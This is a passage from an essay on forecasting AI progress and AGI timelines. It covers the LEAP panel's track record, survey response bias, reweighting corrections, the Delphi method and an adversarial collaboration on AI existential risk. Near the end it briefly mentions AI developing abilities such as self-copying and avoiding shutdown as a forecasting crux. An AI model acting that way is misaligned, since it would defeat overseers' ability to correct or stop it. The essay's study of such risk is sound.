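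*Introducing LEAP* lists its members. Besides 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, there are four kinds of expert:

- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 are professors
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 economists, mostly professors
- 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks

In the first three sets of questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons. Superforecasters expected less than the experts in 26% and more in 4%, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly in the rest.

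The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is small, though hard to interpret because the comparisons overlap. The similarity counts against the idea that a stake in AI makes people forecast faster progress. People in the AI industry have more to gain from excitement about AI than economics professors do, yet as a group they did not forecast noticeably faster progress. Only a quarter of the industry members work at the five leading companies, so the panel is a weaker test of the idea for those companies' staff.

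The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, expected much faster progress than the panel's median expert. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman thought companies would probably develop AGI before the end of Donald Trump's second term.

### How the panel's forecasts have fared

Many of the panel's forecasts have become outdated within a year. The table combines results from the Institute and from Todd, a panel member.

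| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert: 10% chance by 2027, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
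| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every error underestimated the speed of progress, but some errors are smaller than they look. The programming result appears to have come five years early, but a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. A forecast of 14% therefore means about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

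The forecast of task length shows more clearly how the panel went wrong. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. To reach the median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months, which matches METR's average since 2019 for tasks that AI completes half the time. At the faster pace since 2024, it would reach between 6 and 10 hours by then. The median expert had in effect extended the older, slower trend. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two trends.

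LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the reasons panelists gave for their forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate publicity. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Another argued that Olympiad questions can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

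OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes about two months after DeepMind's window closed. The executive with the most to gain from a bold forecast had named the right problem and nearly the right date, so forecasters who discounted his statement because of his motives made their own forecasts less accurate.

Some of the low forecasts reflected how long mathematicians take to check a proof rather than AI's ability. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize, and many sceptical panellists argued that this made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible. The median of 10% therefore understates how likely the panel thought the proof itself was.

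### Superforecasters move towards the specialists

In April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

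The dates assume that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, so they include any time the experts might take to agree. A forecaster who expects the technology in 2040, followed by several years of argument about whether it qualifies, should give a date in the mid-2040s.

Three years is a small difference compared with the experts' uncertainty, since their middle 50% runs from 2039 to 2065. But superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts for a nearer milestone, AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

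In 2022, superforecasters gave the AI achievements that followed less than half the probability that experts did. When the two groups disagreed in 2025, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The panel rates how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, about halving the gap.

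The superforecasters moved towards the experts' views, as careful outsiders should when evidence spreads, if specialists see it first. They may also have moved because they had read what the experts thought. The panel's published averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but on the resolved questions, moving towards faster progress made the superforecasters more accurate.

### A question that did not measure a probability

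The Institute at first misreported one of the panel's most widely quoted results. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

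Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist sees a 30% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will vote "rapid", and a 70% chance of progress so slow that nobody will. Averaging the possible votes gives an answer of 30%, but choosing the most likely vote gives zero. Somebody else might also answer 30% because they are certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will vote "rapid". Their answer would describe an expected disagreement about what had happened.

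The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected its text on 25 November 2025. The corrected text says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Quoting the figure as the chance of near-AGI by 2030 repeats the original mistake.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed considerable progress. In it, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. Members of the Institute replied that respondents would understand this.

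In a comparison of five groups published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios but asked people directly how likely each scenario was. Economists gave, on average, a 61% chance that progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. The moderate scenario includes robotaxis that can drive anywhere a person can and AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert five days.

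### Five groups and one growth rate

The same study helps test whether people's jobs shape their forecasts, because the AI staff it surveyed came from the organisations that build the most advanced models. In each of the five groups, the median respondent expected considerable advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

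The forecasts agree more closely than one might expect, given that some people make them for a living or use them to raise money. This suggests that company leaders' early dates are not typical of their employees' forecasts.

The respondents disagreed much more about AI's consequences than about the technology. When Karger and colleagues broke down the disagreement about the long-run economy, beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI mattered more than beliefs about how soon it would exist. Individual answers varied widely, but if the rapid scenario came true, experts on average expected growth of around 4% a year, and they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

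### A group chosen for early dates

Neither the tournament nor the panel recruited people because they expected AGI soon. A survey by the AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, came close to doing so. The AI Digest found most of the survey's 421 forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. If selection made specialists too optimistic about everything, this group should have expected too much from AI in 2025. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

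| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
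| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated AI performance on only one of the five tests, and their revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of that error arose because the organisers gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but even tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

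The group also did well compared with forecasters whose views were less extreme. Early in 2025, its members predicted that AI would reach 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and it did. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026. AI passed that score before 2026 began and had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the panel had expected AI to master the test by the end of 2030.

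These results show that people with early dates for AGI can be good at predicting a year of progress, but not that their dates are right. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Their dates for AGI are decades apart, mainly because Lifland thinks test scores are a better measure of progress towards it than Erdil does. A forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be badly wrong about how far AI is from AGI. Checking predictions of test scores therefore cannot reveal any selection bias in how forecasters get from those scores to a date for AGI.

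### Todd's comparison and the record of company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared how different groups had forecast AI's abilities. Superforecasters and the public underestimated those abilities most, AI experts underestimated them less, and company leaders overestimated them slightly. As a rule for converting leaders' forecasts, he suggests that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

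Todd has a stake in finding that almost everyone underestimated AI progress, because critics accused him of repeating company hype after he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he scored his own forecasts and reports that they underestimated progress as well. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were much too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

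Company leaders fare much worse in a stricter record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026, it listed one of five settled predictions as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of that year. Another miss, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, is not evidence about company leaders.

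The two records conflict less than they seem to. If a leader predicts something within six months and it takes a year, the Ledger records a miss and Todd records a small error. Lenient and strict graders likewise reached very different scores for Kurzweil's predictions. The Ledger also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

The right adjustment to leaders' longer forecasts depends on the kind of error they make. If they are always up to a year early, AGI forecast to arrive in five years would arrive in five or six. If events always take up to three times as long as they predict, it could take fifteen. Todd's rule fits both cases because he derived it from short forecasts, where the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart.

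### Test scores, the economy and jobs

Many of the forecasts scored so far are about AI test scores, because these resolve quickly and leave little room for argument. They may exaggerate how much forecasters have underestimated progress, because organisers tend to ask about tests on which AI still does badly, and companies then work to improve on those tests. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier contest on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, found that participants expected too little progress on tests but too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications.

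Forecasts about the wider economy have needed less correction. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish researchers found a similar fall but no strong link between that fall and employers' adoption of AI. In May 2025, Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

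Revenue is the main economic measure that forecasters have clearly underestimated. It grew faster than even the AI Digest's forecasters expected, as customers began paying for AI much sooner than predicted. But a company can spend heavily on AI long before it needs fewer workers or produces much more, so AI revenue can be high while employment holds steady, at least for a time. The panel's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. That would make the next few years the first real test of forecasts about jobs.

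## Correcting for who is asked and who is heard

A survey can largely correct for who speaks and who is heard, because its organisers decide whom to ask. Correcting for who enters a field is harder, since it requires information about people who never joined.

### Asking a defined population

To replace volunteered statements, an organiser lists a population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and puts the same question to all of them. The organiser also has to keep the answers that contain no date. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results:

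| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 |
| 11–25 years | 3 |
| 26–50 years | 14 |
| More than 50 years | 50 |
| Never | 50 |

The median of all 123 answers is more than 50 years away. Keeping only the 23 answers within 50 years would move the median to 26 to 50 years away.

Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the averages in their 2012–2013 survey. Only seven of the 170 respondents said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, too few to matter much, but 28 said it would never reach 90%. Including those 28 would move the median for the 90% question to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, so the published median of 2075 is probably too early.

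Enthusiasts were also more likely to reply. The response rate was 65% among people at two AGI conferences and 10% in a Greek association of AI researchers. The AGI group made up 20% of those invited but 42% of respondents, and it gave the earliest median, 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 for the other three groups. The average of the four medians is 2045 when weighted by the number of respondents in each group and 2048 when weighted by the number invited.

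The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it a "biased questionnaire". To find out whether other sceptics had also stayed away, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to tell.

### Who answered the survey of AI researchers

For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. To attract people regardless of their opinions, they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. They kept "never" answers by recording them as 100 million years.

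A response rate of 15% still leaves room for a large error. Suppose researchers who expect human-level AI before the survey's median date are twice as likely to respond as the rest. Then only a third of all researchers expect it by that date, instead of half.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, but citations had no significant effect on the dates people predicted. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others, so the low response rate in Asia probably made the overall median slightly too late.

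A public profile seldom shows when someone expects human-level AI, so this comparison could miss the most important difference. Other figures limit some of the possible bias:

- Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. If all of them gave early dates, removing them would move the median only to the 54th percentile of the original answers.
- Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. If all of them expected later dates than the median, including them would move it to the 59th percentile.

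Neither figure covers the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100. If 30% answered, the payments would total $120,000, compared with about $139,000 in 2023. There would be fewer than half as many answers, but a small sample with a high response rate can be more reliable than a large one with a low rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace agrees that paying some people much more than $50 would help measure the remaining bias.

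### The wording of the question

The survey's dates depended heavily on how the organisers asked for them. They assigned versions of the questions at random, so differences between the versions cannot come from who took part. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines outperform people in every occupation |
|---|---|---|
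| In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% | Not asked |
| What is the chance within 50 years? | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents who had to name a year gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 20 years, while those who had to name a probability gave only 30% for the same period. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. They gave both versions of the question equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

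The difference between tasks and occupations is even stranger, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain it. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and did not include an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Analysts can also get different dates from the same answers by combining them differently. The published dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations come from averaging respondents' probabilities. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions, used medians instead of averages, and got 2073.

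These effects make comparisons between groups risky. The two ways of asking about tasks produced forecasts 17 years apart, almost as large a difference as the 18 years between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI collection. A gap between specialists and outsiders is evidence of selection only if both groups answered the same version of the question.

### Objections to the survey

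Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints from several researchers, mostly about the finding that half of respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who fear extinction, and he objected that some required respondents to assume human-level machines would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

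Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the survey's organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation, and suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take the risk seriously. She said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. AI Impacts later added that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines also gave a median risk of 5%.

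That is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the estimate of risk, but it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased. Mitchell was right that senior researchers responded less, though this seems to have made little difference to the dates. Her objection about the missing conferences is harder to answer, because comparing people within the chosen conferences can't show what people elsewhere would have said.

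### Reweighting the members of a field

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would leave out everyone who chose another career. Weighting can correct for this if the analyst knows how likely people with each forecast were to join the field. The analyst then weights each researcher's answer by the inverse of that probability, so that it also represents similar people who stayed out.

Suppose people's chance of joining a field is inversely proportional to how long they expect to wait for the event. To correct for this, we would weight each member's forecast in proportion to their expected wait.

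| Expected wait | People | Chance of joining | Members | Weight of each member | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 40 years | 100 | 10% | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 80 years | 100 | 5% | 5 | 80 | 400 |

The median member expects to wait 20 years, but the weighted median is 40, the same as the median for all 300 people. Weighting also works in the earlier example, where entry lowered the median from 40 years to 25. Entry multiplied the original bell curve by 2^(−*z*), and weighting by the expected wait multiplies the result by 2^*z*, which restores the curve and its 40-year median. Weighting loses some precision because a few sceptics get much of the weight. A hundred weighted members are about as informative as 62 people chosen at random from the original group.

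The analyst has to know how strongly people's forecasts affected their decision to join. The table shows the corrected median for the same field, whose members' median forecast is 25 years, under different assumptions about the strength of this effect.

| Effect of halving the expected wait on the chance of joining | Corrected median |
|---|---|
| No effect | 25 years |
| 1.4 times as likely | 31 years |
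| Twice as likely | 40 years |
| Four times as likely | 65 years |

The members' forecasts fit every row equally well, because this kind of entry moves the bell curve without changing its shape. Researchers could find the right row by asking students for their forecasts before they choose a career and then recording who joins the field. They would need to base the weights on those early forecasts. If good evidence had moved every member's forecast from 40 years to 25 after they joined, weighting by current forecasts would wrongly move the median back to 40.

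If only people who expected the event within 20 years joined the field, no weighting can recover the original median. Nobody in the field would expect a longer wait, so any weighted median would stay below 20 years.

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a more general correction for problems such as estimating wages from data on people who chose to work. Applied to forecasters, it models both the decision to join and the forecast, and allows unmeasured traits, such as optimism, to influence both. To work well, it needs a factor that affects whether people join but not what they believe.

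Suppose a field offers scholarships to a random half of a group of students. Of those without an offer, 2% join, and they expect an average wait of 20 years. Of those with an offer, 20% join, and they expect 27 years. (These are geometric averages.) If students' inclination to join follows a bell curve, the keenest 2% are on average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the keenest 20% are 1.40 above it. The expected wait therefore rises by 35% as inclination falls by 1.02 standard deviations. Continuing at the same rate down to the average student gives about 41 years. As a formula,

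average log wait of members = average log wait of everyone − *c*λ

where λ is the members' average inclination, in standard deviations above the mean, and *c* shows how closely a strong inclination goes with a short expected wait.

The weak point is extrapolating from the keenest students to the average one. A different curve would give a different answer, and we may not be able to tell from the members' forecasts which curve is right.

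The same idea could help with surveys. Before the main 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another, and the paid group responded at a much higher rate. If the unpaid respondents gave earlier dates than the paid ones, researchers who expect AI soon are probably more willing to take part.

### Shifting the date by part of the gap

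Without data on entry, a reader can make a rougher correction by estimating how much of the gap between two groups comes from knowledge. In the MIRI collection, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. If knowledge explains a share *k* of this 18-year gap, the corrected date is 2051 − 18*k*.

| Share of the gap that knowledge explains | Corrected date |
|---|---|
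| None | 2051 |
| Half | 2042 |
| All | 2033 |

This correction treats the other AI researchers as unbiased. They also chose to work on AI, which may make 2051 too early, but they may have been slow to notice new evidence, which would make it too late. Nobody has measured *k*. A reader who thinks knowledge is equally likely to explain all of the gap or none of it should take both 2033 and 2051 seriously instead of settling on 2042.

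The size of the shift also depends on whether the reader adds years to the forecast or multiplies the wait. Measured from 2010, the other AI researchers' median wait is 1.8 times as long as the AGI researchers'. If a specialist now gives a median of the end of 2030, four years away, adding the 18-year difference between the groups moves it to the end of 2048, while multiplying the wait by 1.8 moves it only to early 2034. Multiplying makes more sense if disagreement shrinks as an event approaches.

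Moving every specialist's date later would have made many recent forecasts of AI capabilities worse, because AI experts had mostly underestimated progress already. Selection may still have pushed their dates earlier, but another error outweighed it. For example, if selection moves a date three years earlier and underestimating a trend moves it five years later, the forecast is two years late, and correcting only for selection would make it five years late.

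A correction should therefore start from the forecasters' overall record, where they have one. Todd's rule for stretching company leaders' forecasts does this. Forecasters of AGI have no such record, so their predicted dates need a different check.

### Trends and base rates

A trend forecast projects when a measured quantity will reach a chosen level. Two people who use the same data and rule will get the same date, even if one is an optimist and the other a sceptic.

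In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues roughly checked researchers' forecasts by asking how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take twenty years at that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about all tasks. This is only a partial check, because the same respondents estimated the distance covered.

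Lifland and colleagues extend a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If the speed-up is 1.5 times today and the remainder doubles every five months, the speed-up will be two times after five months, three times after ten, five times after 15 and nine times after 20. The forecaster still has to decide what speed-up would make human programmers unnecessary. In this example, choosing 17 times instead of nine moves the forecast only five months later. Lifland and colleagues previously relied on the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation.

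Optimism can still affect which trend a forecaster picks, or which level counts as success. Fixing both before calculating the date makes this harder.

A base-rate forecast relies on how often similar efforts succeed, rather than on the details of a technology. One simple rule, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, uses only the length of the record so far. Researchers have pursued human-level AI for about 70 years without success, so the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of achieving it in the next year, a 12% chance in the next ten years and a 50% chance by about 2097.

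That date depends on what the forecaster counts. Suppose half of all AI research effort to date came in the last five years. If effort continues at that rate, the total will double in ten years, and a version of the rule that counts effort instead of years gives an even chance by about 2036. Dates from more elaborate models also vary. Grace and colleagues list median dates from 2052 to after 3000 for earlier models, compared with 2039 to 2060 for forecasts based on judgement.

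Trends and base rates can help a reader estimate *k*. Specialists' early forecasts are more likely to reflect knowledge if a trend that an outsider could calculate leads to roughly the same date than if only the specialists' own judgement supports them. The trends that Lifland and colleagues extended in November 2026 lead to dates earlier than either median in the MIRI collection, so they don't support moving specialists' dates later. But these trends rest largely on one company's data and concern only AI research. Forecasters have no comparable trend for the step from AI research to every other kind of work, and the base rates are too uncertain to replace one.

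## Correcting for pressure to agree

Organisers can preserve what people thought before they listened to each other, which weighting cannot recover later, by changing the speaking order or by asking each person what they expect the others to say.

### Independent impressions first

The simplest method is to have people write down a forecast before they hear anyone else's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-week tournament on COVID-19 deaths in which forecasters worked alone for the first four days and could not see the message boards or the group's forecasts.

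Independent impressions are most useful when people report them separately from their final forecasts. Suppose five people have heard that a famous forecaster expects AGI in 2030, and each moves their own date halfway towards it.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impression | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 | 2048 | 2060 | 2040 |
| Final forecast | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | 2039 | 2045 | 2035 |

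Someone who sees only the final forecasts gets a median five years earlier, and a range half as wide, than the original forecasts would give. If the five people say how far they moved, a reader can undo the effect. For example, someone who moved halfway to 2030 and ended at 2035 must have started at 2040.

Deferring can still be sensible for someone who has to act on a forecast date. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke asks people only to say whom they defer to and how. He accepts an admission that they have no view and don't know whom to trust as a clear answer. Admitting uncertainty may also help people learn. In the experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants repeatedly shared and revised their answers. Those who first said they were unsure learned more than those who began with a confident wrong answer, and social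 influence made confident errors worse.

Delaying discussion until everyone has answered probably loses little accuracy. Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, note that most experiments have found no dramatic advantage for groups that share information before judging. But the method works poorly for people who already know the famous predicted dates, because they can't easily tell what they would have thought without seeing those dates.

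### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, including Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to let experts exchange views without the pressure of a meeting. It works in rounds:

1. An organiser puts the question to each expert separately and keeps their answers anonymous.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers and, in many versions, the reasons people gave for unusual answers.
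3. Each expert answers again, with or without a change.
4. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the median as the group's forecast.

In an early application, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate as they converged.

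Controlled comparisons use questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found twelve studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who never interacted, two in which they were less accurate and two in which they were about equal. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to experts predicting when a new technology will arrive.

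An earlier review, by Fred Woudenberg in 1991, was much less favourable. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods, and thought participants agreed mainly because the organiser kept showing them the group's answer. Anonymity removes the fear of contradicting a particular colleague, but people can still conform to a median. Exchanging reasons may reduce this. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less than those who saw only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

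The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends collecting many perspectives but warns that merging them can replace diverse views with a consensus. Delphi organisers can reduce that risk by publishing the first round alongside the last. If the middle half of the forecast dates runs from 2030 to 2065 in the first round and from 2034 to 2042 in the last, and the experts can't name evidence that justified the narrower range, the first range is probably a better guide to how uncertain they should be.

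### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

When everyone in a group shares a view, its leader can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether this works as well as having a member who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case with other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. She learned that two of them agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some groups, a third person, B, agreed too. In others, B argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both versions, so any difference in the participant's thinking had to come from whether she believed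 B was sincere.

In an earlier study, the devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Participants in that study did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have explained the result. Nemeth and colleagues therefore compared three versions, in which participants knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, knew that the devil's advocate disagreed with it, or did not know either way. A sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did in any of the three versions.

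Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference when they put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Initial disagreement among members about which option to choose did more to prevent a one-sided search for information than a devil's advocate did.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to speak, because a majority gets its power from being unanimous.

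These results suggest that a workshop on AGI should invite an economist who expects slow progress instead of asking a believer to imitate one, though none of them shows that dissent makes forecasts more accurate. A field that attracts people who expect AGI soon may have few sincere dissenters of its own. The National Research Council advises organisers to recruit people of different ages, specialisms and countries, and calls it a common mistake to ask only older, well-established experts. When organisers can't find anyone who holds a particular view, the council suggests using a red team, whose members play the part of an opponent, but the dissent experiments suggest trying hard to find a real opponent first.

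### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

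| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for "cruxes". These were questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

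It is hard to find a crux that would bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20% and Bob puts it at 1%. As a possible crux, they consider whether AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030.

| | Ann | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI will show the ability | 60% | 10% | – |
| Risk estimate if it does | 24% | 5.5% | 18.5 points |
| Risk estimate if it does not | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 points |

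The 19-point gap will narrow whatever happens, but only because Ann and Bob disagree about how likely the ability is. If they gave it the same chance, they would expect the gap to average 19 points afterwards, because a person's possible future estimates must average to their current one. People with similar expectations for the next few years therefore have few useful cruxes, however much they disagree about the rest of the century.

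The best question for bringing the groups closer was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, were not a strong crux of the disagreement.

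The groups barely moved closer together, although each could summarise the other's arguments well. This is evidence that they didn't disagree only because they hadn't heard the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues found a deeper difference in the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. People can reason carefully from such different assumptions and still disagree, without any pressure from their friends.

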